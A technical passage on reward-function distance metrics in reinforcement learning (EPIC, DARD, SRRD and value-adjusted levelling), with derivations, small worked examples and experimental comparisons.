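
γE[F(s',A,S'')] = γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γΦ(s')

−E[F(s,A,S')] = −γE[Φ(S')] + Φ(s)

−γE[F(S',A,S'')] = −γ²E[Φ(S'')] + γE[Φ(S')]

The shaping terms all cancel. EPIC's proof needs its two random states to have the same distribution, but DARD's proof works even when S' and S'' have quite different distributions. DARD's proof also requires no assumptions about τ, so equivalent rewards get the same output even if the transition model is badly wrong.

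In the two-state world, a uniformly random action leads to A or B with equal chance from either state. S' and S'' are then both uniform, and DARD turns (0, 1, 0, 0) into (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125), as EPIC does with uniform D_S. If D_A gives "go to A" probability 0.9, the result matches EPIC with D_S = (0.9, 0.1). For DARD to give a different answer from EPIC, the agent's location must limit where it can go next.

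### The term that still pairs unconnected states

The averages of R(s,A,S') and R(s',A,S'') include only steps that the agent could take. The average of R(S',A,S'') may include impossible steps, because S'' is a state the agent can reach from s' but may not be able to reach from S'.

For the step from cell 50 to cell 51 on the line of cells, S' is 49 or 51, and S'' is 50 or 52. Three of the four combinations are neighbouring cells, but the fourth is an impossible jump of three cells, from 49 to 52. If the reward ignores the action, a quarter of this one average therefore comes from that jump. This is much better than EPIC's jumps, and Wulfe and colleagues expected learned rewards to tolerate such jumps.

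The last term also takes the most computation. In EPIC it is a constant and can be dropped, but in DARD it varies with s and s', so it has to be kept. With 64 sampled actions and a deterministic transition model, computing it takes 64² = 4,096 reward evaluations per transition.

### Bouncing balls and a robot arm

Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal while avoiding other balls that move at random. If two states are paired at random, every ball jumps to a new place with a new velocity. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. The researchers added a bonus for reaching the target and lengthened the time between states, so that nearby transitions would have clearly different rewards.

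They measured the distance from the true reward to five others:

- Shaped is the true reward plus a shaping term based on the distance to the goal.
- Feasibility equals Shaped on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones.
- Regression is a neural network fitted to the values of Shaped on real transitions.
- Shuffled regression is the same kind of network, trained on randomly paired states like those in EPIC's averages.
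- Preferences is a network trained on comparisons between stretches of behaviour.

They then trained an agent on each reward and scored the agent by the true reward. The distances below are computed from a random policy's transitions and multiplied by 1,000.

| Reward | Balls, DARD | Balls, EPIC | Balls, return | Reacher, DARD | Reacher, EPIC | Reacher, return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
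| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 642 | 12.2 | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled regression | 12.3 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 30.9 | 27.3 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 28.4 | 690 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 110 | 697 | 10.8 | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

The Feasibility reward isolates the problem because an agent in the environment can never distinguish it from Shaped. DARD gives it a distance of 0 from the true reward. In Bouncing Balls, EPIC gives it 642, the same as the plain Pearson distance between the true reward and Shaped without canonicalization. This is probably because random noise averages out to about zero, so EPIC subtracts almost nothing and leaves the shaping in place.

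EPIC gives the regression reward a distance of 690, which is worse than the 642 it gets without canonicalization and close to the 707 or so expected for unrelated rewards. Yet the agent trained on this reward did as well as the one trained on Shaped. Training the network on shuffled pairs reduces the EPIC distance to 14.4, which is good evidence that the high distance comes from evaluating the network on unfamiliar transitions.

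Bouncing Balls is a hard test for EPIC by design. The researchers gave the networks input features that they expected to cause this failure, including the squared change in the other balls' positions, which is small for real steps and very large for random pairs. The Reacher networks took only the state, action and next state as input, as in the experiments by Gleave and colleagues.

In Reacher, the agent trained on the preference reward gets a return of 32.8, against 82.3 for the regression reward. EPIC nevertheless places the preference reward closer to the true reward, at a distance of 165 against 182. The standard errors are about 4 and 11, so this order could be chance, but EPIC still doesn't show that the preference reward is much worse. DARD orders the two correctly, with distances of 63.5 for the preference reward and 49.7 for the regression reward, and standard errors of about 2.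 With transitions from an expert policy, DARD's gap widens to 251 against 184, while EPIC's distances are again slightly in the wrong order, at 170 against 175. The plain Pearson distance also orders the two rewards correctly on expert transitions, at 136 against 112, so the correct order alone is weak evidence for DARD's canonical form.

In Reacher, the ordinary and shuffled regression rewards produce about equally good agents, but DARD puts the ordinary one farther from the true reward, at 49.7 against 30.9. Wulfe and colleagues attribute the gap to slightly unrealistic transitions from the mismatched pairs in DARD's last term.

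All the learned rewards in the table are fairly close to the true one, so the researchers covered a wider range by generating 128 Reacher rewards with random weights on the distance from the target, the size of the action and the bonus for reaching the target. Agents trained on rewards with a small DARD distance generally earned more. The sign of the bonus mattered most, since an agent with a negative bonus learns to stay away from the target. Some rewards with a small DARD distance still produced agents that performed poorly, apparently because the reward was so sparse that training needed more time.

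### When the transition model is itself learned

Outside simulations, the transition model usually has to be learned from data. Wulfe and colleagues trained neural networks to predict how the state changes after one action and repeated the comparison with them. In Bouncing Balls, the distances for the regression and preference rewards were 29.0 and 108, almost the same as before. In Reacher, they were 46.6 and 63.4. DARD only needs predictions one step ahead, so errors do not build up as they would over a long simulated trajectory.

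Reacher under expert coverage was an exception, as the distances for the two rewards fell from 184 and 251 to 143 and 210. An expert keeps the arm's tip close to the target, where a tiny movement can change whether it earns the bonus. The learned model tended to predict positions too far from the target, clearly outside the bonus zone. Rewards are easier to predict there, so the learned rewards looked more accurate than they were. A video on the project page for *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* shows the model's predictions nearly matching the true next states, except in some fast movements.

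A wrong transition model can cause errors in either direction. If it produces impossible next states, DARD may report a difference between two rewards that agree on everything that can happen. If it leaves out real events, DARD may miss a difference. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts collisions because they are rare in its data. Two rewards that differ only on collisions might then look equivalent. DARD would still detect the difference if the coverage distribution contained collisions, because its formula starts with the reward for the observed transition.

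### Small time steps and other weak spots

DARD subtracts an average of nearby rewards from each reward. When those rewards are almost identical, little remains except the errors of the learned reward. This happens in many robotics tasks, where the state barely changes between time steps and the reward varies smoothly, for example with the distance to a goal.

PointMaze is such a task. For a regression reward, DARD gave a distance of 195 under random coverage and 480 under expert coverage, while EPIC gave 14.8 and 34.2. A distance of 480 corresponds to a correlation of 0.54. The agent trained on this reward did worse than one trained on the true reward, with a return of −8.0 against −4.7, but that hardly justifies such a low correlation. When the researchers made the time step five times longer, DARD's distances fell to 16.3 and 47.5, much closer to EPIC's 6.3 and 25.4. The original task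 also had little shaping for canonicalization to remove, because the network had learned the unshaped reward. The plain Pearson distance under random coverage was just 6.6.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes DARD as more predictive and accurate than EPIC. The results in Bouncing Balls and Reacher fit that description, but other comparisons are closer. Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and measured how well each distance correlated with regret, the return lost by optimizing the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. These rewards were random tables of numbers, not trained networks that can be wrong on unfamiliar transitions, so DARD's main advantage did not apply.

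*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* used DARD and EPIC to identify which agent a reward came from, in 28 combinations of environment and reward type. DARD was more accurate in 12 of them and less accurate in 16. These comparisons relied on incomplete samples of transitions, which cause difficulties for both methods.

### The output may describe a different task

Skalse and colleagues object to the structure of DARD's transformation. If n(s) is the average reward of one random step from s, E[R(s,A,S')], then two of the terms DARD adds, γn(s') − n(s), are ordinary shaping with n as the potential. The remaining term, −γE[R(S',A,S'')], depends on s and s' jointly, and in general it can't be split into a function of s plus a function of s', as a shaping term must be. DARD's output can therefore lie outside the shaping class of its input, and Skalse and colleagues say it is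 unclear whether the two rewards even have the same policy ordering.

A small change to the two-state world shows that the ordering can differ. Suppose the door out of B locks, so both actions in B lead back to B. Going from B to A is now impossible, but the reward function still has an entry for it. Let that entry be −8, so the reward is (0, 1, −8, 0). An agent in A earns 1 by going to B and 0 by staying in A forever.

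To transform the reward for staying in A, note that S' and S'' are each A or B with equal chance. The last average therefore covers all four entries and equals (0 + 1 − 8 + 0)/4 = −1.75. The average reward for leaving A is n(A) = 0.5, so the transformed reward is

0 + 0.5·0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5·(−1.75) = 0.625

The same calculation gives 0.25 for going from A to B and 0 for staying in B. Under the transformed reward, the agent earns 0.25 by going to B and 0.625/(1 − 0.5) = 1.25 by staying in A. A transition that can't happen is the only reason the preference has reversed.

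EPIC also uses the −8, but it only adds shaping, which doesn't change the ordering. With uniform D_S, its canonical reward is (0.625, −0.625, −2.875, 2.875). Going to B and staying there now earns −0.625 + 2.875 = 2.25, and staying in A earns 1.25, so going to B is still better by 1.

Two further objections, one about repeated application and one about the mean of the output, apply in the locked-door world even when the impossible entry is 0.

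| Reward | AA | AB | BA (impossible) | BB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After DARD once | −0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After DARD twice | −0.359 | 0.25 | 0.156 | 0 |

Applying the transformation a second time changes the reward again. The entries in the middle row average 0.031, while EPIC's canonical reward always averages zero over its own state and action distributions. Because of this zero mean, Skalse and colleagues can rewrite the EPIC distance as an ordinary distance between two rewards of equal size. They do not know whether the DARD distance can be rewritten this way. Wulfe and colleagues also do not prove any limit on regret, so a small DARD distance does not guarantee anything about behaviour.

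DARD is not a canonicalization under the definition in the first section. It is still enough for someone who only needs a distance that shaping doesn't change, but not for someone who wants to read the canonical reward or train an agent on it.

### A three-state cycle

Skalse and colleagues also show that impossible transitions alone can create a positive DARD distance. Their example has three states, two actions and γ = 0.9. Either action moves the agent from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. Both rewards are 0 on every possible transition, so every policy has a return of 0 under either reward. On impossible transitions, the first reward is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and the second is the reverse.

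Suppose the distributions are uniform. For a possible transition, every term in the formula is the reward of a possible transition, so both transformed rewards are 0. For an impossible transition, the last term uses the transition with both states shifted one step around the ring. That transition is also impossible, and its reward averages 0.5 over the two actions. DARD subtracts 0.9·0.5 = 0.45, which leaves 0.55 where the reward was 1 and −0.45 where it was 0. Wherever one transformed reward is 0.55, the other is −0.45. Their correlation is −0.993 and their distance is 0.998, almost the maximum.

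This proves that DARD is not complete, meaning that two rewards can be far apart even when using one in place of the other does not reduce performance. But the example relies on how Skalse and colleagues define the distance. They draw the two states of each transition independently, so two thirds of the transitions in the comparison are impossible. Wulfe and colleagues allow any coverage distribution and used real transitions in their experiments. On the ring's real transitions, both transformed rewards are 0 everywhere, so their correlation is undefined.

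The same point holds in the locked-door world without that assumption. The rewards (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −8, 0) agree on every possible transition. If the coverage distribution puts equal weight on the three possible moves and none on the impossible one, the DARD distance between them is still 0.92. The EPIC distance is 0.87 with uniform D_S. These numbers are extreme because the world is tiny and the −8 is large compared with the other rewards. In a larger environment, the impossible pairs in DARD's last term would usually be close to real transitions, and a learned reward would be less likely to be so inaccurate on them.

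### Can the environment change?

The value 0.87 is a mistake if the door will stay locked, but not if someone unlocks it, because the two rewards then have different best policies. The best policy is to keep switching states under (0, 1, 0, 0), and to go to B and stay there under (0, 1, −8, 0). EPIC covers impossible transitions for this reason, and its distances in PointMaze still predicted how well agents did after the wall moved.

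DARD assumes that the environment will work in much the same way when the agent is deployed. Wulfe and colleagues state this assumption and recommend DARD for physical settings where it is reasonable. They also accept that someone who doesn't know the transition function could justifiably treat two rewards as different even if they disagree only on impossible transitions.

A learned reward's arbitrary values on impossible transitions can justify a large distance if those transitions might become possible. For example, if a wall might be removed, an agent could be trained on whatever the network returns for walking through the gap, and a bad value there would be a real defect. However, most of the pairs in EPIC's averages are transitions that no change to the environment would make possible, such as a home robot teleporting.

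## Canonical forms computed from incomplete data

EPIC and DARD average over transitions that may never have occurred. A learned reward function still gives a value for such a transition, though the value may be arbitrary. Often, however, the only information about a reward is a log of transitions and their rewards, such as recorded games or hospital records, which provides no value for transitions missing from it.

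Clement Nyanhongo, Bruno Miranda Henrique and Eugene Santos, in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, call this problem transition sparsity. It arises because limited data collection misses many possible transitions and the environment rules out many others.

### Two batches and a wrong denominator

EPIC's sampling procedure compares rewards on N_V transitions and takes its averages over a second batch, B_M, of N_M state–action pairs. Its estimate for a transition (s,a,s') is

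R(s,a,s') + (γ/N_M) Σ R(s',u,x) − (1/N_M) Σ R(s,u,x) − (γ/N_M²) ΣΣ R(x,u,x')

The single sums run over all pairs (x,u) in B_M, and the double sum combines every state in B_M with every pair. DARD's estimate uses only the entries of B_M whose states follow s or s', and divides by the number of those entries.

The error arises because EPIC's denominators count transitions whose rewards are missing. Suppose B_M has eight entries, but the log contains rewards for only three of the eight transitions out of s. EPIC sums those three rewards but still divides by eight, which treats the missing rewards as zero. If the reward contains shaping, this step removes only three eighths of the potential of s.

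Nyanhongo and colleagues measured the effect in a world with eight states and one action. The reward was 1 plus a shaping term, with γ = 0.5 and random potentials between −20 and 20. They drew new potentials 1,000 times and each time computed EPIC's canonical reward for the step from state 1 to state 2. All 1,000 rewards are shaped versions of the same constant, so the canonical reward should always be 0. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0 with every transition in the sample, 2.84 with about 33% of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing. If the potentials were uniform, the raw reward for this step would have a standard deviation of about 12.9, so with 77% of the transitions missing, more than half of the spread due to shaping would remain after canonicalization.

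In the two-state world, a single missing transition can make canonicalization harmful. Suppose the log contains AA, AB and BA but not BB. We compare the reward (0, 1, 0, 0) with its shaped version (0, 2, −2, −1) on the three recorded transitions. The two rewards are equivalent, so the distance between them should be 0. The plain Pearson distance is 0.26, while EPIC's estimate is 0.35.

### Deriving SRRD

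An obvious repair is to average only over next states that appear in the data. This is where the derivation of the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) begins. Let S₁ be the states that follow s' in the data, and S₂ the states that follow s. Let S₃ be all the states that recorded transitions start from, and S₄ all the states they lead to. The first attempt is

C₁(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄)]

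Applying C₁ to a shaped reward removes Φ(s) and Φ(s'), but leaves

E[γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄)]

In EPIC, S₁ and S₂ would have the same distribution for every transition, so this leftover would be constant, but here their distributions depend on s' and s, so it varies. In the two-state example, C₁ gives a distance of 0.42, which is worse than EPIC's estimate with the wrong denominators.

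The next step cancels each of the four leftover potentials by adding the reward of a further transition out of the corresponding set. For instance, adding γ²R(S₁,A,k₁), where k₁ is any set of states, contributes −γ²Φ(S₁), which cancels the first term, and γ³Φ(k₁), which is new. Doing this for all four sets leaves

E[γ³Φ(k₁) − γ³Φ(k₄) + γ²Φ(k₃) − γ²Φ(k₂)]

The sets k₁ to k₄ are free choices, and the leftover vanishes if k₁ = k₄ and k₂ = k₃. Nyanhongo and colleagues set the first pair to S₅, the states that follow S₁, and the second pair to S₆, the states that follow S₂. The result has eight terms:

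C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) − γR(S₂,A,S₆) + γR(S₃,A,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,A,S₅)]

In the final version S₂ excludes terminal states, where an episode ends.

The first six terms involve only steps from a state to its successors. The last two average over transitions from S₃ to S₆, the successors of S₂, and from S₄ to S₅, the successors of S₁. Many of these transitions will be missing from the data. But S₃ contains all of S₂, and S₄ contains all of S₁, so the first average can at least use the transitions from S₂ to S₆, and the second can use those from S₁ to S₅. This is why S₅ and S₆ are chosen this way, and why S₂ excludes terminal states.

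If every state can lead to every other and the data are complete, EPIC, DARD and SRRD give the same canonical reward. If the transition BB is missing, their canonical rewards differ. The table shows the distance each method computes between the two equivalent rewards, first with missing rewards counted as zero and then with averages over recorded transitions only.

| Canonical form | Missing rewards count as zero | Recorded transitions only |
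| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| EPIC | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| DARD | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| SRRD | 0.12 | 0.08 |

SRRD removes most of EPIC's error. DARD does better still, because its formula uses the missing transition in only one place.

SRRD also avoids the previous section's objection to DARD, that DARD's output may describe a different task. Each term SRRD adds depends on s or on s', but not both. If S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution and no states are terminal, these terms are potential shaping, up to a constant. The potential of a state is the expected reward of the next two steps, with a correction for where they lead. S₃ and S₄ have nearly the same distribution in a log of long episodes, because each state the agent enters, except the last in an episode, is also the next one it leaves.

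One could continue the pattern to a third step and beyond. Each round multiplies the bound on the leftover by another γ but requires more sets of states, so Nyanhongo and colleagues stopped at two. They also decided against value functions, which take all future steps into account, because computing one can take about as much computation as training an agent.

### How far the theorem goes

The theoretical case for SRRD rests on a quantity called the relative shaping error. Its numerator is the leftover shaping, ignoring any part that is the same for all transitions. Its denominator is nZ, where n is the number of terms in the canonical form and Z is the largest absolute unshaped reward in the data. No canonical reward can exceed nZ. If M is the largest absolute potential, the theorem gives these upper bounds on the error:

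SRRD: M/(3Z)

DARD: 2M/(3Z)

EPIC: M/Z

The theorem covers two equivalent rewards sampled on the same transitions. It also assumes that almost no "forward" transitions are missing, meaning those whose next state follows from their starting state and action. The worst case is then that all other transitions are missing.

| Canonical form | Leftover that varies between transitions | Largest leftover if γ = 1 | Terms remaining |
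| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPIC | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | 2M | 2 |
| DARD | E[γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(S')] | 2M | 3 |
| SRRD | E[γ³Φ(S₅) − γ²Φ(S₆)] | 2M | 6 |

The proof bounds the leftover by 2M for all three methods. SRRD gets a better bound only because its formula has more terms left to count in the denominator. Padding a formula with extra terms would therefore improve its bound without removing any shaping.

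Comparing the leftovers gives a better argument. Each step into the future multiplies the potentials by γ, so with γ = 0.7, the value in the grid experiments below, the largest possible leftover is 1.7M for EPIC, 1.19M for DARD and 0.83M for SRRD. SRRD's leftover also averages the potential over more states, which probably makes it vary less.

The assumption about forward transitions is hard to satisfy. The published estimate of E[R(S₁,A,S₅)] pairs every state in S₁ with every state in S₅. On an open grid, s' has four neighbours, and two moves from s' can end in nine different cells. A single move connects only 16 of the resulting 36 pairs, so more than half of the assumed forward transitions are impossible and cannot appear in any dataset. Nyanhongo and colleagues warn that the order of the bounds may not hold in practice.

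### Tests with equivalent rewards

Their first experiment used a 20×20 grid and a simplified version of Bouncing Balls on a board of the same size. They generated a reward and a shaped copy, so the correct distance between the two was always 0. The shaping terms were one to five times as large as the reward. Some rewards were polynomials of the state and action features, and others were a random number for each transition. They then used a random policy to collect a separate sample for the reward and for its copy, over 1 to 2,000 episodes, and measured the distance on the transitions that both samples shared. They ran 200 trials at each setting.

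When one move in ten was a jump to a random state, more episodes increased coverage, and all three methods improved. SRRD's distances approached 0 with the least coverage, followed by DARD's and then EPIC's. With no random jumps, coverage stayed below 10% regardless of the number of episodes. SRRD still gave clearly lower distances than the others, while EPIC did barely better than the plain Pearson distance.

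Adding noise that is not potential shaping narrowed the gap. SRRD kept its lead when the noise was no larger than the largest reward. With noise up to five times that size, none of the three did noticeably better than skipping canonicalization.

Results were less encouraging in a smaller test, where the researchers inferred a reward on a 15×15 grid from an agent that usually moved right or down, then compared two shaped samples of it. The two rewards are equivalent, so the correct distance is 0, but the SRRD distance was between 0.56 and 0.64, depending on which policy collected the data and for how long. The researchers treat 0.58 as the benchmark because that is the distance when the data include every possible transition, but it corresponds to a correlation of only 0.33. Impossible combinations like those between S₁ and S₅ probably account for much of the error. EPIC and DARD did worse,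 with distances between 0.63 and 0.70.

### Two other ways to handle missing rewards

The researchers also tried averaging only over recorded transitions, as in the right-hand column of the two-state table, and called the results unbiased estimates. On the grid, these estimates generally gave lower distances than the two-batch method when coverage was low, and the difference shrank as coverage grew. SRRD remained the best of the three, especially below 20% coverage.

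Another option is to fit a model to the recorded rewards and use its predictions for the missing ones. Linear regression worked better than decision trees or neural networks. It reduced the distances for polynomial rewards, which are fairly simple functions of the features, but the original estimates were usually better for sinusoidal and random rewards. This is expected for random rewards, which have no pattern to learn. Regression also brings back the problem DARD was meant to avoid, since most of the predictions are for impossible transitions. SRRD is least affected because it uses fewer such predictions.

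### Recognizing an agent by its reward

The largest experiment tested whether the distances could identify the agent behind a reward. For each agent, the researchers collected many sets of trajectories and obtained a reward from each set. Some rewards were hand-written formulas or game scores. Others were inferred from behaviour using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, AIRL, or PTIRL. PTIRL looks for a reward that ranks one agent's trajectories above those of other agents.

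A nearest-neighbour classifier then labelled each test reward with the most common agent among its k nearest training rewards. The researchers used 70% of the rewards for training, tuned k and the discount by cross-validation, and repeated the procedure 200 times. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, averaged over the four kinds of reward.

| Domain | Groups to tell apart | None | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
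| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gridworld | 10 movement policies | 72.9 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Bouncing Balls | 10 movement policies | 49.4 | 52.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| Drone Combat | 10 swarms with different abilities | 70.0 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 80.7 |
| StarCraft II | 10 combinations of units and strategy | 72.5 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3 levels of human skill | 67.7 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
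| Robomimic (robot arm) | Expert, machine and mixed human demonstrations | 81.7 | 84.5 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 5 groups of diagnoses | 56.7 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 60.9 |

Over all 28 combinations of domain and reward type, the average was 73.6% for SRRD, 70.0% for DARD, 69.9% for EPIC and 67.3% without canonicalization. SRRD significantly outperformed DARD in 24 combinations, EPIC in 22, and no canonicalization in all 28. Its largest gain was for PTIRL rewards in Drone Combat, where it reached 78.3%, compared with 65.1% for DARD and 63.7% for EPIC. Its average lead over EPIC was 5.5 points for hand-written rewards and 3.2 for inferred ones. Nyanhongo and colleagues attribute this difference to the potential shaping they added to the hand-written rewards, whereas inferred rewards may also differ in ways that no canonicalization removes.

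The medical result is weaker than it looks. Of the 409 patients, 187 were in the group with substance abuse or mental health diagnoses, so always guessing that group would be right 46% of the time. All 200 repeats drew on the same patients, so the significance tests for this result overstate the evidence.

Telling agents apart is also a different goal from predicting what an agent trained on a reward will do. The EPIC and DARD experiments trained new agents on each reward and checked whether the distance predicted their returns. The SRRD experiments did not include this test, so SRRD's practical advantage is established only for recognizing shaped copies and for classification.

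### Computing costs

The amount of computation grows with N_V·N_M for EPIC and with N_V·N_M² for DARD and SRRD. DARD has one double sum that changes from one transition to the next, and SRRD has four.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* estimated EPIC with 1,024 transitions and 128 samples for the averages. For each reward, averaging over the samples for both s and s' takes about 262,000 evaluations, and a double sum over the same samples could take up to 16.8 million. Computing the averages exactly in a large problem would take far more. A problem with 10,000 states and 100 actions has 10 billion transitions, while SRRD with 100 entries in each batch needs on the order of a million evaluations.

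SRRD's double sums depend on only one end of the transition, so a program could compute them once per state and reuse them. It couldn't do this for DARD's double sum, which depends on both ends.

When states are continuous, the same state almost never occurs twice, so a log contains hardly any successors to average over for a given state. In StarCraft II, which updates about 16 times a second, the researchers therefore first grouped similar states and actions into clusters. The distance then depends on the clustering as well as the data.

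### Judging a reward by whole trajectories

All these distances need a reference reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends the distances for offline evaluation when the data contain the true rewards. Many logs don't contain them, and several recent methods use judgements about whole trajectories instead.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. It needs no canonical form, because shaping does not change the ranking of two sets of infinite trajectories with the same distribution of starting states. But real recordings are finite, so the shaping term for the final state, γ^T Φ(s_T), remains and can change the ranking if the recordings are short or γ is close to 1.

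*The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) evaluates reward models for robots on 250 recorded episodes, 50 for each of five tasks. People gave each episode partial credit, and the study measures how well a model's average reward over the episode reproduces their ranking. Shaping could change that average, but this matters little here because the models predict task progress, which leaves much less freedom than an arbitrary reward does.

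Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, start from pairs of trajectories, one preferred and one rejected. They train a policy to imitate the rejected behaviour, then improve it step by step towards the preferred behaviour, which gives a series of policies in known order. A candidate reward scores well if it ranks the policies in the same order.

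Their experiments also show that estimating a canonical form can produce large errors. They tested the best-performing of the STARC distances that Skalse and colleagues defined, but not SRRD. The exact STARC distance between a reward and its shaped copy is 0, but the estimate was 1.32 in a task where the agent must find a key and open a door, and 0.67 in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In HalfCheetah, a reward with a small bonus for an unrelated goal was estimated to be closer to the true reward, at 0.25, than the shaped copy was, even though the shaped copy is equivalent to the true reward.

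Their own score was 0.98 in the door task and 0.99 in HalfCheetah for both the true reward and its shaped copy. With the small bonus, it fell to 0.64 and 0.75. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient gave all of these rewards a perfect 1. But Wang and colleagues' method can't work from a log alone, because it has to run each policy in the environment to score it under the candidate reward.

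## Subtracting a policy's value function

EPIC, DARD and SRRD estimate the shaping in a reward from averages over one or two steps, whereas a value function covers all future steps. As the first section showed, adding a shaping term with potential Φ lowers the value of every policy in state s by exactly Φ(s). If we then shape the reward again, using a policy's new value function as the potential, Φ cancels.

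Skalse and colleagues turn this into a canonicalization called value-adjusted levelling (VAL). For a fixed policy π, it is

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')], with S' drawn from τ(s,a)

The average runs over the next states the environment can produce, so the canonical reward doesn't depend on s'. To get a STARC distance, one canonicalizes two rewards by VAL or another suitable rule, divides each by its norm, and measures the distance between the results.

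### The proof

VAL is linear because V^π(s) is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward function. The weight of each transition is the expected discounted number of times the agent makes it, starting from s and following π. In the two-state world, an agent that switches at every step has V(A) = (4/3)·AB + (2/3)·BA.

To check that shaping cancels, replace R(s,a,S') with R(s,a,S') + γΦ(S') − Φ(s), and V^π with V^π − Φ. The formula becomes

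E[R(s,a,S') + γΦ(S') − Φ(s) − V^π(s) + Φ(s) + γV^π(S') − γΦ(S')]

All the terms in Φ cancel, which leaves the original c(R).

S'-redistribution keeps the expected reward of every state-action pair the same. The first term of VAL is that expected reward, and V^π depends on the reward only through such expectations, so S'-redistribution doesn't change VAL's output either.

The output is also equivalent to the input, because the method applies potential shaping, with V^π as the potential, and an S'-redistribution that replaces each reward with its average over next states. Two rewards with the same canonical form are therefore equivalent to each other.

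Unlike EPIC and DARD, VAL ignores impossible transitions. In the locked-door world, where both actions in B lead back to B, the rewards (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −8, 0) differ only on a transition that cannot happen. DARD gave them a distance of 0.92 and EPIC 0.87. Under a uniformly random policy, both rewards have V(A) = 2/3 and V(B) = 0. VAL turns both into −1/3 for staying in A, 1/3 for going to B, and 0 for either action in B, so the distance between them is 0.

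### The canonical reward is an advantage

In reinforcement learning, Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a once and following π afterwards:

Q^π(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + γV^π(S')]

The advantage of an action, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), measures how much better the action is than what π does on average in that state. This is the same expression as VAL, so the canonical reward is the advantage function of π. Skalse and colleagues had already proved, in the paper that introduced S'-redistribution, that the advantage function of any policy determines the reward exactly up to shaping and S'-redistribution.

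Under the reward (0, 1, 0, 0), the policy "always go to B" has values V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 0. An agent that stays in A for one step and then goes to B earns 0.5 instead of 1, so the canonical reward for staying in A is −0.5. From B, going to A and back earns 0.5, while staying in B earns 0, so the canonical reward for moving from B to A is 0.5. The policy's own moves have an advantage of 0, so the full canonical reward is (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0).

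In general, the canonical reward averages zero over π's actions in every state, so π has value zero everywhere. This property identifies the canonical reward. Shaping with a potential Φ changes V^π by −Φ, so if two equivalent rewards both give π a value of zero everywhere, the potential separating them must be zero. The two can then differ only by S'-redistribution, and averaging over next states removes that difference.

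Choosing π therefore means choosing which behaviour counts as zero. Both hand-made rules from the first section are instances of VAL. The policy "never move" gives zero reward for staying put, and "switch every step" gives zero reward for moving. The table applies four policies to the reward for going from A to B and to the reward for going back. The distance is the L2 distance between the two canonical rewards after dividing each by its L2 norm. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 1.41 for perpendicular canonical rewards, and 2 for opposite ones.

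| Policy π | (0, 1, 0, 0) becomes | (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniformly random | (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125) | (−0.125, 0.125, 0.375, −0.375) | 0.89 |
| Always go to B | (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.77 |
| Switch every step | (−2/3, 0, 0, −1/3) | (−1/3, 0, 0, −2/3) | 0.63 |
| Never move | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.41 |

The uniform policy gives the same canonical rewards as EPIC with uniform D_S, and halving the resulting distance of 0.89 gives EPIC's distance of 0.45. The distance depends on π much as EPIC's depends on D_S. The two rewards look unrelated when π is "never move" but fairly similar when π is "switch every step", which is optimal for both.

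### Why the policy must stay fixed

Subtracting the value function of each reward's own optimal policy meets most of the requirements, but it isn't linear, because the weights in the value function then depend on the reward through the policy. The resulting canonical reward measures how much return each mistake loses. Skalse and colleagues show that the optimal advantage function also determines the reward exactly up to shaping and S'-redistribution.

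Switching at every step is optimal for the reward (0, 1, 0, 0), so this rule gives (−2/3, 0, 0, −1/3). For the opposite reward, (0, −1, 0, 0), an optimal agent never goes from A to B. The optimal value is therefore zero in both states, and the rule leaves the reward unchanged. The two canonical forms don't add up to zero, even though the original rewards do.

Re-optimizing the policy for each reward distorts distances. The two canonical forms are perpendicular, so the distance between exact opposites is 1.41, the same as for unrelated rewards. With any fixed policy, the canonical form of −R is minus the canonical form of R, and the distance is 2. This holds even if the fixed policy is optimal for one of the rewards. For example, using "switch every step" for both rewards turns (0, −1, 0, 0) into (2/3, 0, 0, 1/3), as it should. Re-optimizing would also require training an agent on every reward.

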